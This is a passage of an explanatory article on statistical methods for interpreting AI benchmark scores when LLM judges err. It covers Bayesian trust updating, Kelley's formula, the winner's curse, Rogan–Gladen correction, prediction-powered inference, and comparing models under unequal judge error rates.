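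Gilda and Gilda suspected their harness because scores kept stopping at 90.5% of the best published result. The ceiling was real, and it arose because the language model under test kept choosing the same embedding model (a component that turns text into numbers). Meanwhile, their unit tests, integration tests and inspection of the output all missed the fault that recorded failures as successes. The resulting scores had aroused no suspicion, and they found the fault only by a forensic search of the database. A surprising score is a good reason to check an evaluator, but it doesn't establish that the evaluator is wrong, and a team that investigates only surprising scores will miss errors that match its expectations.

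### Several passes, from one evaluator or from many

Suppose the same evaluator marks the same model three times and passes it each time. If an unreliable evaluator tosses a new coin each time, it is unlikely to give three passes in a row. The probability that the model meets the standard rises from 0.3 to 0.56 after the first pass, 0.68 after the second and 0.79 after the third. Trust in the evaluator drops to 0.375 after the first pass, then climbs to 0.71 by the third.

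An unreliable evaluator that passes everything behaves differently from one that gives random verdicts. If the evaluator is equally likely to be perfect or always lenient, the first pass raises the probability to 0.46, and a hundred more passes leave it there. In *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, Claveau identifies a limitation of Bovens and Hartmann's model, which is that it treats unreliable sources as randomizers. This limitation is serious for AI judges because a biased judge may repeat itself almost perfectly, as two of the judges that Norman and colleagues tested did. A reader who applies the random version of the model to such a judge will mistake consistency for reliability.

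Separate evaluators help more if their faults are unrelated. With the same starting figures, two independent passes raise the probability to 0.79 and three raise it to 0.92. Agreement can even favour the less likely claim, which Bovens and Hartmann's chapter *Testimony* (2003) calls "too-odd-not-to-be-true" reasoning. Suppose two evaluators, each with a 50% chance of being reliable, look for the single error in a 20-step proof, and an unreliable one picks a step at random.

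| | One evaluator names a step | Two independent evaluators name the same step |
|---|---|---|
| Proof with 2 steps | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| Proof with 20 steps | 0.53 | 0.96 |

Any given step of the 20-step proof was less likely to contain the error, but two evaluators who were guessing would rarely pick the same one. But if both have learned from the same data to flag step 14, their agreement on it is only slightly stronger evidence than one evaluator's verdict.

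### Whether people revise trust in this way

Jens Koed Madsen and his co-authors compared people's judgments with Bovens and Hartmann's model. The model predicts that, in certain circumstances, trust in a source that reports an unlikely claim first falls, then recovers as other sources confirm the report. In the example above, trust in the first evaluator falls from 0.5 to 0.375 when it passes the model being tested, then rises to 0.53 after a second evaluator agrees and 0.61 after a third. Participants in this line of research did lower their trust at first and raise it again as positive reports accumulated. They lowered it once more, as they should under Bovens and Hartmann's model, when they learned that the sources shared a background.

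In *Adults show selective responses to unreliability based on the strength of counterevidence*, Blakey, Melis and colleagues (2025) tested whether people work out for themselves that a source is unreliable. The 120 participants, all university students, watched videos in which an informant indicated one of two places where a reward might be. One informant was always right, and another was right half the time, which is no better than chance. After a wrong choice, half the participants saw a black cross and then the reward appearing in the other place (strong feedback), while the rest just got no reward (weak feedback).

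Participants in both groups followed the unreliable informant less often than the reliable one, and the difference was larger with strong feedback. This difference appeared after only two or three misleading trials. The strict reliable-or-random model assumes that reliable sources never err, so one misleading trial is enough to show that an informant is unreliable, but people may sensibly allow a good informant an occasional mistake. When the researchers then had the two informants compete, only the strong-feedback group consistently preferred the reliable one.

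The strong-feedback participants learned the truth after every choice, which readers of benchmark scores almost never do. If the result carries over, readers will be slow to identify a bad evaluator from experience alone. It may not carry over, because a touchscreen game with a right answer every few seconds is very different from a leaderboard. The experiment also measured whom people followed next, but not whether they gave up beliefs they had already formed from what the bad informant told them.

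In an earlier study by some of the same researchers, two-year-old children, dogs and pigs failed to tell the two informants apart and followed both less often as the task changed. Blakey and colleagues acknowledge that the subjects may have concluded that both informants were unreliable, or may just have become less sure what to do. After one LLM judge fails an audit, a reader may similarly make the mistake of distrusting scores from all LLM judges, including those that nobody has found fault with.

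### Updating on the score or on the report

A reader may learn that an evaluator was random only after forming a view from its verdict. In the running example, the probability that the model meets the standard starts at 0.3 and rises to 0.56 given a pass, and it should return to 0.3 when the reader learns that the pass came from a random evaluator. Probability theory can easily express such undercutting, and Matthew Kotzen is among the philosophers who have proposed formal accounts of it.

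Yet one standard rule for changing beliefs seems unable to produce this result. In ordinary conditionalization, a person who learns something adopts the probability that they had earlier assigned on the supposition that it was true. Richard Jeffrey generalized this to experiences that make nothing certain, such as seeing a cloth by candlelight and becoming 70% confident that it is green. If experience directly changes the probability of E, Jeffrey's rule gives every other claim A the new probability

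P₊(A) = P(A | E) × P₊(E) + P(A | not E) × P₊(not E)

The conditional probabilities P(A | E) and P(A | not E) stay as they were, a feature that philosophers call rigidity.

Jonathan Weisberg argued in 2009 that rigidity rules out undercutting. Before looking at a wall, a person regards its colour and the lighting as unrelated. Looking makes them confident that the wall is red, but under Jeffrey's rule the two remain unrelated. So if they later learn that the lights are red, their confidence that the wall is red can't fall.

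In the evaluator example, the chance that the evaluator is reliable starts at 0.5 whether or not the model meets the standard. Suppose a reader sees the pass and directly raises the probability that the model meets the standard from 0.3 to 0.56. By rigidity, the chance of reliability is still 0.5 in both cases. Learning that the evaluator is random therefore fails to lower that probability from 0.56.

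Wagner (2011), in *Is conditioning really incompatible with holism?*, blames the choice of alternatives to which Weisberg applied the rule. Rigidity fails for those alternatives, he argues, and with a suitable set Jeffrey's rule allows later evidence to undo the earlier reasons. For the evaluator, a suitable set consists of the four combinations of model and evaluator. After a pass, their probabilities are:

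| | Evaluator reliable | Evaluator random |
|---|---|---|
| Model meets the standard | 0.3750 | 0.1875 |
| Model falls short | 0 | 0.4375 |

If the evaluator turns out to be random, only the right-hand column remains, and 0.1875 out of 0.625 is 0.3.

Brian Miller, a philosopher at Rice University, replies that conditionalization is only part of the Bayesian account of learning from perception, and that the other part can introduce the missing connection between colour and lighting. Gallow, in *How to Learn from Theory-Dependent Evidence*, accepts that both conditionalization and Jeffrey's rule fail here, because neither covers evidence whose meaning depends on one's background theory. He proposes a new rule that includes conditionalization as a special case. Huber (2014), in *For True Conditionalizers Weisberg's Paradox is a False Alarm*, denies that there was ever a problem for Jeffrey's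 rule, or for ranking theory and Dempster–Shafer theory, two rival systems to which Weisberg had extended his argument.

Benchmark readers can mostly avoid the dispute, which concerns beliefs that come directly from experiences the perceiver may be unable to put into words. A score comes with a statement, such as "this judge passed this model", and conditioning on that statement automatically connects the model's quality with the judge's. The problem returns for a reader who remembers only the impression that the model is good. A spreadsheet that stores "capability: 0.56" without the verdict behind it has the same defect, because nobody can work out the revised number from the 0.56 alone.

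### Scores as numbers: Kelley's formula

Most benchmark results are percentages and not passes. Test theory has had a formula for these since the psychologist Truman Kelley proposed it in the 1920s:

estimated true score = r × score + (1 − r) × group mean

Here r is the reliability coefficient, the share of the variation in a group's scores that reflects real differences between its members. If the observed scores have a variance of 100, and 20 of that comes from luck in the questions or the marking, r is 0.8. If the group mean is 60, a score of 90 is then adjusted to 84 and a score of 40 to 44.

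The low score goes up because extreme scores are usually partly due to luck, and a model at the bottom has probably had bad luck. Multiplying the scores by 0.8 instead would give 72 and 32, which treats a noisy evaluator as a lenient one and makes the lower estimate worse than the raw score. Kelley's estimate also has a standard error, in this example √(0.8 × 0.2 × 100), or 4 points, so the true score behind the 84 could easily be 78 or 90.

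Kelley's formula corrects only random error, because its "true score" is the one from test theory, which includes any systematic error. If the judge gives every model 10 points too many, r stays at 0.8 and the mean becomes 70. The model that should have scored 90 now scores 100, and the formula returns 94, which still includes the whole 10-point error. A high reliability coefficient makes this worse in practice, since a reader who applies the formula will barely adjust the score.

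The choice of group is also debatable. A score of 90 becomes an estimate of 84 if the model's group averages 60, and 88 if its group averages 80. So two models with identical answers can get different estimates because one comes from a better-known laboratory. This may well reduce error on average, but it is hard to defend to the lesser-known laboratory. Benchmark maintainers who want to report what each model did on the test should publish the raw score alongside any estimate.

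Kelley's weight r is the same for every score, however surprising, whereas in Bovens and Hartmann's model an unexpected report reduces trust in the evaluator. To combine the two, suppose that scores in the group follow a bell curve with a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 10, that r is 0.8, and that there is a 10% chance the evaluator is broken and produces any number from 0 to 100 with equal probability. An observed 70 then gives an estimate of about 68, close to Kelley's answer. An observed 95 lowers the chance that the evaluator works from 90% to 7%, because a working evaluator would hardly ever produce a 95, and the estimate is only 62.

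So the higher score leads to the lower estimate. This follows from the assumptions, but it depends heavily on the bell curve, which makes a genuine 95 extremely rare. In a field where new models sometimes score far higher than old ones, anyone using a curve fitted to the old ones will mistake a real advance for a broken test.

### Why the leader's score is too high

Leaderboards don't make this correction for the top model, whose score is more likely than most to have been raised by luck. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. If two models both have a true score of 70% and each answers a separate set of 500 questions, the standard error of each score is about 2 points, and the higher score will on average be 1.2 points too high. With ten such models, the top score will on average be about 3 points too high. The effect is smaller on a real leaderboard because the models answer the same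 questions, so luck partly affects their scores in similar ways.

Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimated the effect for 14 benchmarks. They repeatedly drew a random sample of a benchmark's tasks, smaller than the full set, and re-ranked all the models on it. Each time, they recorded how far the sample's winner scored above its own result on the full benchmark. They then scaled the average excess down to match the full number of tasks and subtracted it from the leader's published score. They used smaller samples because ordinary resampling fails when several models are nearly tied.

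SWE-bench Verified had 500 tasks and 173 entries as of February 2026, with two systems sharing the lead at 79.2%. The method lowered both scores by 0.9 points, to 78.3%, and other ways of resampling lowered them by 1.1 to 1.2 points. The 0.9-point adjustment is small, but it is larger than seven of the 13 increases in the record during 2025, which had a median of 0.8 points. Each of the two leaders came first in about 30% of the samples, and the third-placed system came first in 26%. The researchers put 13 systems in the top tier.

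Across the 14 benchmarks, the adjustment to the leader's score ranged from 0.09 points on WildBench, which has 988 tasks, to 3.86 points on a LiveBench category with 50 tasks. Halving the inflation takes roughly four times as many tasks. To test the correction, the researchers ranked models on half of each benchmark's tasks and checked the winners on the other half. The correction reduced the average error in the winner's score from 2.38 points to 0.73.

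A reader who already uses Kelley's formula with the right group doesn't need a further correction for the winner's curse. The formula estimates the true score of a model with a given observed score, and that estimate is the same whether or not the model is in the lead. But the formula requires assumptions about how true scores are distributed. The resampling method avoids these, but it assumes the tasks are independent draws from a common pool.

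Neither method removes the evaluator's systematic errors. Xu and colleagues took the published answers and the judges' marks as given, and they note that rerunning the judges would add variation that needs separate assessment. Selecting the top-scoring model should make these errors worse too. When many models are close in quality, the judge is likely to overrate the one that ranks first, and this advantage doesn't shrink as the benchmark grows, as luck in the questions does.

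### Limiting confidence to the weakest signal

A more drastic suggestion is that confidence in an overall evaluation should never exceed the reliability of its weakest component. Gilda and Gilda call violations of this rule "trust inflation" and blame averaging. In their example, a model scores 0.92 for reasoning, 0.41 for factuality, 0.95 for fluency and 0.88 for coherence. The mean is a respectable 0.79, but the minimum is 0.41.

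They also propose a ceiling for each type of evidence, whatever the sample size:

| Type of evidence | Ceiling |
|---|---|
| LLM judge or crowd annotation | 0.70 |
| Structured rubric or automatic metric | 0.85 |
| Controlled human evaluation or A/B test | 0.95 |
| Mathematical proof | 1.00 |

An evaluation that combined an LLM judge with controlled human ratings would have a reliability of at most 0.70. Each result would also have an expiry date, after which its reliability would drop to a minimum value that marks it as uncertain, not disproved.

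They allow alternatives to the minimum through a family of weighted averages, in which one sorts the scores and chooses how much weight the low ones get. In their example, putting all the weight on the lowest score gives 0.41, splitting it between the two lowest gives 0.65, and equal weights give the mean. They ask evaluators to state which weights they chose, and recommend the minimum for safety-critical decisions and wherever one failure makes the other scores meaningless. For example, high marks for coherence can't make up for poor factuality, because a coherent falsehood is still false. But English and Spanish performance can fail independently, and in such cases they allow evidence to add up.

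For independent evidence about the same claim, taking the minimum gives the wrong answer. Suppose a model has even odds of meeting the standard, and human raters who are right 95% of the time pass it. The probability that it meets the standard is then 0.95. If an independent judge who is right 70% of the time also passes it, the probability rises to 0.98, but capping it at the reliability of the weakest signal would lower it to 0.70. A developer could then restore the 0.95 by hiding the judge's favourable verdict, and a rule for honest reporting shouldn't reward that.

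When a claim depends on two things both being true, capping its probability at the lower of their two probabilities is sound but not especially cautious, because the cap is the highest value the claim's probability could have. If one has a probability of 0.95 and the other 0.70, the probability of both is between 0.65 and 0.70, depending on how they are related.

The ceilings have weak support. Gilda and Gilda base the 0.70 partly on a finding that language models' self-assessment is "25–39% faithful", but those figures come from a study of whether reasoning models disclose what influenced their answers, and no calculation derives 0.70 from them. A fixed ceiling also doesn't change with measured performance. Zhu measured both error rates of the checklist judge, but its ceiling would still be 0.70. Gilda and Gilda acknowledge that they have no large-scale validation and describe the ceilings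 as defaults for the research community to adjust.

Their main illustration uses HELM, a set of public leaderboards from Stanford. Among 54 models on ten tests, none of the five with the highest average score were among the five with the highest minimum score. But they report that the ceilings had no effect on this ranking. The difference came from models that did badly on a particular test, which is no reason to distrust the scores if the test was marked well. Some of the low values also come from a translation test that uses BLEU, a measure of word overlap with a reference translation, on which the leading models get about 0.26. A BLEU score isn't a share of correct answers, so when it is a model's lowest score, the minimum mostly reflects that test's scale.

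## Correcting one score for known error rates

For interpreting a single score, measured error rates are more useful than a fixed ceiling or a rough level of trust. A reader who knows the evaluator's sensitivity and specificity can predict the observed score that each true score would produce, and so work backwards from the observed score to the true one.

### From the true score to the observed score and back

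The judge in the running example accepts 90% of correct answers and rejects 70% of wrong ones. If a model answers 30 of 100 questions correctly, the judge passes 27 of the correct answers and 21 of the 70 wrong ones, so the observed score is 48%. In general,

observed score = sensitivity × true score + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true score)

Collecting the terms that contain the true score gives

observed score = J × true score + (1 − specificity)

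where J is Youden's J, here 0.6. A model that gets everything wrong still scores 30% with this judge, and each further point of true score adds only 0.6 points. Solving for the true score gives

true score = (observed score + specificity − 1) / J

Rogan and Gladen published this correction for disease tests in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978). The share of people who test positive corresponds to the observed score, and it is a bad estimate of how common the disease is.

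| Observed score | Corrected score | Change in points |
|---|---|---|
| 48% | 30% | −18 |
| 70% | 66.7% | −3.3 |
| 75% | 75% | 0 |
| 84% | 90% | +6 |

The change reverses direction at 75%. At that crossover point, the judge fails as many correct answers as it passes wrong ones, and the two kinds of error cancel. Its position is

crossover = (1 − specificity) / ((1 − specificity) + (1 − sensitivity))

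which is 0.3 / 0.4 for this judge. Below the crossover, wrongly passed answers outnumber wrongly failed ones, and above it the reverse holds.

The 84% should be corrected up to 90%, so lowering it to 80% because the judge is poor increases the error from 6 points to 10. Exact matching never accepted a wrong answer among the 141, so its crossover is at zero and every raw score above zero is too low.

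### Corrected scores above 100%

With these error rates, the judge should pass between 30% and 90% of any model's answers. An observed pass rate of 93% would give a corrected score of 105%, and a pass rate of 25% would give −8%.

A small excess can be due to chance. But if a perfect model answers 1,000 questions, the standard error of its observed score is just under one point, so 93% is more than three standard errors above the expected 90%. More likely, the judge's error rates on this model's answers aren't 0.9 and 0.7. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, make the same point about disease surveys, where an impossible estimate may mean that the assumed error rates are flawed or don't apply to the people surveyed. Lee and colleagues cut their intervals off at 0% and 100%, which is reasonable for an interval, but reporting only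 a corrected score of "100%" hides the evidence that the correction doesn't fit.

### What the correction costs in precision

Researchers usually estimate the error rates from a calibration set, which adds uncertainty. For n judged answers, and a calibration set with m₁ correct and m₀ wrong answers, Lee and colleagues give the variance of the corrected score as

variance = [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ² q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁] / J²

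Here p is the observed score, θ the corrected score, q₁ the sensitivity and q₀ the specificity. The first term is the sampling error of the observed score. The second comes from uncertainty about the specificity and matters most for weak models. The third comes from uncertainty about the sensitivity and matters most for strong models. Dividing by J² accounts for the correction, which enlarges every difference between scores.

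With 1,000 judged answers, an observed score of 70% and 100 trusted labels of each kind, the three terms are 0.00021, 0.00023 and 0.00040. Their sum divided by 0.36 is 0.0023, which makes the standard error 4.8 points. The corrected score is 66.7% ± 9.5 points, compared with an uncorrected 70% ± 2.8 points. The correction moves the estimate by only 3.3 points but more than triples the margin of error.

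Marking more answers would barely reduce the margin of error, which would still be 8.2 points with an unlimited number. Knowing the error rates exactly would reduce it to 4.7 points with the current number of answers.

For small samples, Lee and colleagues add one success and one failure to each count in the calibration set, so that 70 correct rejections out of 100 become 71 out of 102. They also add about two successes and two failures to the judged answers and shift the centre of the interval slightly. In the running case, the adjusted interval is 57% to 77%, almost the same as before. The adjustment matters more if a judge makes no mistakes on, say, 20 labelled answers, because the unadjusted formula would then use an error rate of exactly zero.

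Lee and colleagues simulated this judge 10,000 times at each of 21 true scores. The adjusted interval contained the true score close to 95% of the time, while the naive interval almost never did, except at a few true scores. They also tried the method on Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two anonymous answers. With GPT-4.1-mini as the judge and a tenth of the votes as trusted labels, the correction brought the average error in six models' win rates close to zero, but the intervals were 18 to 27 points wide.

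Edwards and colleagues give a medical example of how much a corrected estimate can depend on a few trusted labels. In an East African survey, 225 pregnant participants took a rapid HIV test and 12 (5.3%) tested positive. In a separate validation study, the test detected 208 of 221 infections and correctly cleared 31 of 32 uninfected people. Correcting for these error rates gives an estimate of 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. About four-fifths of the variance comes from the 32 uninfected people, and one more false positive among them would have pushed the estimate below zero. Even an evaluator as good as this test, which has a J of 0.91, needs enough trusted labels of the kind that most affects the corrected score.

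The same method works for marks with several levels, such as a six-point scale from "strong reject" to "strong accept". A table of how often the judge gives each mark for each true level replaces sensitivity and specificity. Lee and colleagues simulated a judge that marked 1,000 items and avoided extreme marks. It put about 312 items in "weak accept", where 250 belonged, and the correction reduced this to about 265. In "weak reject", where 300 belonged, the correction reduced the count from 322 to 280, which was almost as far off in the other direction. The correction also made the standard errors for these two levels three to five times as large.

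Sometimes the only question is whether a model's true score clears a threshold, such as 60%. With the judge in the running example, a true score of 60% corresponds to an observed 66%, so one can test the observed 70% against 66%. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) develops a test of this kind for certifying models, which estimates the judge's error rates from labelled answers and then uses the judge's marks on a much larger unlabelled set. The test's own error rate is guaranteed for finite samples. If the judge's error rates were known exactly, the model would pass, because 70% is 2.7 standard errors above 66%. With only 100 labels of each kind to estimate them, the corrected interval extends down to 57%, so the result doesn't establish that the model clears 60%.

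### Using labels on the model's own answers

The Rogan–Gladen correction uses trusted labels only to estimate the judge's error rates. If experts instead label 200 randomly chosen answers from the tested model, those labels also measure the model's accuracy directly. With a true score of 66.7%, the 200 labels alone give a margin of error of 6.5 points, compared with 9.5 for the corrected score.

Lee and colleagues found that, even with an unlimited supply of judged answers, their correction does better than trusted labels alone only if the judge is accurate enough. If the judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be at least about 85%, and higher still unless the true score is near 50%. None of the seven judges they tested was accurate enough on Chatbot Arena, but GPT-4.1-mini was on AlpacaEval, which is easier for judges.

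Prediction-powered inference (PPI), which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses the labels for both purposes. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compares it with the older correction. The example below applies PPI to 1,200 answers from one model.

1. Experts mark a random 200 of the answers and find 130 correct, or 65%.
2. The judge marks the same 200 and passes 138, or 69%, so it is 4 points too generous on this sample.
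3. The judge also marks the other 1,000 answers and passes 70% of them.
4. Subtracting the 4 points gives an estimate of 66%.

The method doesn't use estimates of sensitivity or specificity, so it also works for marks on a continuous scale. The 200 answers must be a random sample of the same kind of answers as the other 1,000.

Step 4 trusts the judge fully on any difference between the two sets of answers. A refinement called PPI++ lets the user choose how far to trust it. It starts with the experts' 65% and notes that the judge passed one point more of the unlabelled answers than of the labelled ones. This suggests that the labelled sample contained slightly too few correct answers. The estimate is therefore

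estimate = 65% + λ × (70% − 69%)

With λ = 1 this is ordinary PPI, and with λ = 0 it ignores the judge. For n unlabelled and m labelled answers, the value that minimizes the variance is

λ = n/(n + m) × θ(1 − θ)J / (p(1 − p))

In the example λ is about 0.53, so the estimate is 65.5%. A more accurate judge or a larger unlabelled set increases λ.

The following margins apply to the running judge, a true score of 66.7%, 200 randomly chosen labelled answers and 1,000 others:

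| Method | 95% margin in points |
|---|---|
| Trusted labels alone | ±6.5 |
| Rogan–Gladen | ±9.6 |
| PPI | ±6.3 |
| PPI++ | ±5.4 |

Chen and colleagues prove that PPI has a smaller variance than Rogan–Gladen in large samples. They also show that for right-or-wrong marks, PPI++ with the best λ matches their most efficient estimator. Ordinary PPI isn't always better than ignoring the judge. With 300 labels instead of 200, its margin would be 5.4 points, compared with 5.3 for the trusted labels alone.

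PPI++ gives a modest gain here. Adding the judge's 1,000 marks reduces the margin about as much as having experts label 93 more answers would.

### When the labelled answers come from another model

Lee and colleagues prefer Rogan–Gladen despite its wider margins, because researchers often reuse old labels. Suppose the labelled answers come from an earlier model with a true score of 30%. The judge passes 48% of them, which is 18 points too many. PPI then subtracts 18 points from the new model's 70% and gives 52%, although its true score is 66.7%. The judge behaves exactly as before, but the old model gave it more wrong answers to pass. With constant error rates, PPI estimates

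J × (true score of the tested model) + (1 − J) × (true score of the labelled answers)

which here is 0.6 × 66.7% + 0.4 × 30%. PPI++ does even worse, with an estimate of roughly 40%, because it starts from the old model's score. Rogan–Gladen takes only the error rates from the labelled set and still gives 66.7%.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, accepts this result but doubts the assumption that the error rates stay the same. If the judge rejects 80% of the new model's wrong answers, but rejected only 70% of the old model's, an observed score of 70% means a true score of 71.4%. Using the old rate corrects the score to 66.7%, which is further from the true score than the uncorrected 70%. A small error in the specificity shifts the corrected score by (1 − θ)/J times that error, so the shift grows as J shrinks.

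Such differences can be large. Fiedler had Mistral Large mark answers to biology questions from MMLU-Pro. The judge's J was 0.38 on answers from Qwen 2.5 7B but 0.09 on answers from Gemma 3 12B. These differences matter even more when someone compares two models' scores. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that response length or style could change a judge's error rates, and suggest estimating the rates separately for groups such as short and long answers, then combining the corrected scores.

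Fiedler also shows that the two methods are closely related. PPI++ works with borrowed labels only when λ is set to 1/J. The running case then gives 30% + (70% − 48%)/0.6, or 66.7%, which is the Rogan–Gladen estimate. Dividing by J produces both the robustness that Lee and colleagues want and the instability that Fiedler warns about.

PPI gives a wrong estimate if the labelled answers are right more or less often than the tested ones, even if the judge's error rates stay the same. Rogan–Gladen is still correct in that case, but it fails if the judge's error rates differ on the new answers, a change that does not always bias PPI. Evaluators who can label a random sample of the tested model's own answers avoid both problems and should use PPI++. Those with only old labels need Rogan–Gladen, and they should have some evidence that the judge's error rates are the same on the new model's answers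 as on the old ones.

### Judges close to chance

The Rogan–Gladen formula divides by J, so it fails when J is zero and magnifies chance errors when J is slightly above zero. If a judge's sensitivity and specificity are both 0.55, J is 0.1 and every model should get an observed score between 45% and 55%. A one-point chance error in the observed score then becomes a 10-point error in the corrected score.

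The next table again assumes a true score of 66.7%, 200 random labels and 1,000 other answers, with judges whose sensitivity equals their specificity.

| J | Rogan–Gladen margin | PPI++ margin |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | ±6 | ±4.6 |
| 0.4 | ±18 | ±6.1 |
| 0.2 | ±37 | ±6.4 |
| 0.1 | ±76 | ±6.5 |

PPI++ works better because its best λ approaches zero as J does. The estimate then depends less on the judge and more on the trusted labels, so its margin never exceeds the 6.5 points those labels give alone.

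This happened in Fiedler's test. For Gemma 3 12B on biology, the Rogan–Gladen intervals covered most of the range from 0% to 100%, while PPI++ gave the most accurate scores overall for single models. Fiedler still recommends making a weaker claim when J is low, rather than simply switching methods. For a single model, the table suggests reporting what the trusted labels show, since the judge adds almost nothing.

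### When the raw score is closer to the truth

A correction removes average error but adds random error, sometimes more than it removes. Greiner showed this for disease surveys in *A decision criterion for the application of the Rogan-Gladen estimator* (2003). According to Fiedler, Greiner approximated the corrected estimate's error and confirmed the approximation with a simulation.

The usual measure is the mean squared error, which is the variance plus the square of the average error. Its square root gives a typical error in points. For the running judge, with 1,000 answers and 100 labels of each kind:

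| True score | Expected raw score | Typical error of the raw score | Typical error of the corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 48% | 18.1 | 6.1 |
| 66.7% | 70% | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| 90% | 84% | 6.1 | 5.0 |

In the middle row, the raw score is the better single guess, as it is whenever the true score is between about 63% and 87%. In this range around the crossover, the judge's two kinds of error nearly cancel. More labels narrow the range. With 1,000 labels of each kind, the corrected score's typical error at 66.7% falls to 2.8 points, and the correction is worth making.

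The raw score's ordinary 95% interval is still wrong in that range. When the true score is 66.7%, the interval contains it only about 37% of the time, so a researcher who keeps the raw score of 70% still needs a wider interval. Researchers also can't easily know in advance that the true score is near the crossover, especially if the error rates are rough estimates. It is sensible to publish the raw score, the corrected score and the corrected interval. Choosing between the two scores after seeing which is higher would bring back the bias that the correction was meant to remove.

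### Limits instead of exact error rates

Sometimes the evidence supports only a range for each error rate. Edwards and colleagues suggest repeating the correction over all plausible values and leaving out any that could not have produced the observed score. If the judge's sensitivity is between 0.85 and 0.95 and its specificity is between 0.6 and 0.8, an observed 70% corresponds to a true score between 55% and 77%. The low end comes from the highest sensitivity and the lowest specificity, and the high end comes from the reverse. This range doesn't include sampling error.

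Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, use such limits to get a single estimate of how often a model fails, for example by giving an unsafe answer. A "positive" mark here means that the judge has flagged a failure. People label a small set of the model's answers, and the judge marks both these and a much larger set. The researchers use the labelled answers to calculate a range for how often the judge catches a real failure and another for how often it flags an acceptable answer.

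By default these are 75% credible intervals, so each has a 75% probability of containing the true rate, given the labels and a starting assumption that all rates are equally likely. For the running judge, with 100 labels of each kind, the ranges would be roughly 0.86 to 0.93 for sensitivity and 0.64 to 0.75 for specificity. A program then searches for the failure rate and the two judge rates that make all the observed marks most probable. If a judge rate leaves its range during the search, the program moves it back to the nearest limit.

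The same search without limits is about as precise as PPI++ in large samples. The limits help when labels are scarce, because a few odd labels can otherwise lead the search to implausible error rates. But limits that exclude the true rates bias the estimate, and very wide limits have no effect. Shen and colleagues analysed the extreme case in which the limits fix each error rate at a single value. If that value is wrong, adding data reduces the random error but not the bias. So a slightly wrong limit can make an estimate more accurate in a small sample but less accurate in a large one. When failures are rare, the more important error rate to get right is the rate at which the judge flags acceptable answers.

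On a set of toxic comments and a set of possibly unsafe answers, the method reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with PPI++ and similar methods, or the typical error by about 5%. A version that groups answers by the judge's confidence and sets limits for each group reduced the mean squared error by up to about 30%, or the typical error by about 16%, with the largest gains where labels were scarcest. The theory covers only fixed limits, but the experiments used the same labels to set the limits and compute the estimate, so only the experiments support the practical version.

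## Comparing models when the evaluator errs

Readers often use benchmark scores only to learn which of two models is better, and the scores do not need to be accurate for that. A judge that adds 10 points to every model's score still ranks the better one first. The comparison can fail if the judge makes different errors on the two models' answers, because the gap between their scores then reflects those errors as well as any difference in quality.

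### Equal error rates

Suppose the judge from the running example, with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, marks two models with true scores of 80% and 70%. It passes 78% of the first model's answers and 72% of the second's. The gap shrinks from 10 points to 6. The constant term in the formula for observed scores is the same for both models, so it cancels and leaves only the factor J, here 0.6:

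observed gap = J × true gap

On average, the better model stays ahead as long as J is above zero.

A smaller gap is harder to distinguish from chance. Suppose both models answer the same 1,000 questions, and only the stronger one is right on 150 of them and only the weaker one on 50. In a question-by-question comparison, a perfect evaluator's marks would show a gap of 10 points, with a 95% margin of error of 2.7 points. This judge's marks would show a gap of 6 points with a margin of 3.4, if its errors on the two models' answers are independent. Testers using this judge would need about 4.5 times as many questions to be as sure which model is better.

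Correcting both scores with the same error rates restores the size of the gap but doesn't make the order more certain. The correction divides both the gap and its margin of error by J, which is 0.6 here, giving 10 ± 5.7 points before allowing for uncertainty about J. It also can't change which model leads, so if the raw order is wrong, the corrected order is wrong too, usually by more points.

### Unequal error rates

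Now suppose the judge is more lenient towards the weaker model's wrong answers, perhaps because that model writes more persuasively. The stronger model's observed score stays at 78%.

| Specificity on the weaker model's answers | Weaker model's observed score | Stronger model's lead |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 72% | 6 points |
| 0.6 | 75% | 3 points |
| 0.5 | 78% | 0 |
| 0.4 | 81% | −3 points |

The weaker model gets 30 of every 100 answers wrong, so each 0.1 drop in the evaluator's specificity on those answers makes it mark three more of them correct. A drop of 0.2 cancels the stronger model's 6-point lead.

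When two models' true scores are closer, a much smaller difference in the evaluator's error rates can erase the gap between them. If the true scores are 71% and 70%, the observed gap is 0.6 points when the evaluator has the same error rates for both models. A difference of 0.02 in its specificity between the models is enough to erase that gap, however many questions the benchmark has.

Among strong models, differences in the evaluator's sensitivity affect scores more than differences in its specificity. When 90% of a model's answers are correct, a change of 0.01 in sensitivity moves its score by 0.9 percentage points, while the same change in specificity moves it by 0.1.

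### A correction borrowed from another model

Correcting a model's score with the evaluator's error rates for another model can widen a false lead. In the last row of the table, the stronger model's observed score is 78% and the weaker model's is 81%. Correcting both with the error rates for the stronger model gives 80% and 85%. The stronger model's corrected score is right, but the weaker model's is 15 points too high, and its false lead has grown from 3 points to 5.

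Fiedler derives a general formula for this error. For a model with true score θ and no labels of its own,

error in the corrected score = [θ × (difference in sensitivity) − (1 − θ) × (difference in specificity)] / J

Each difference is the judge's rate on the unlabelled model minus its rate on the labelled one, and J is the labelled model's.

Fiedler simulated two models with a true gap of 5 points, scored by judges whose sensitivity equals their specificity. One set of runs kept the judge's J 0.05 apart between the two models and varied the judge's overall quality. Intervals from the shared correction contained the true gap less often than intended, even at moderate J, and even less often as J fell. Intervals from PPI++, which used labels from each model's own answers, contained the true gap close to the intended 95% of the time throughout.

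In the other set, J was 0.3 for the first model and the same or higher for the second. With equal J, the raw gap averages 1.5 points instead of the true 5, so the case for correcting it is good. But when the second model's J was 0.3 higher, the shared correction had a larger average error than the raw scores, and its intervals contained the true gap less often.

### A confident result with the wrong sign

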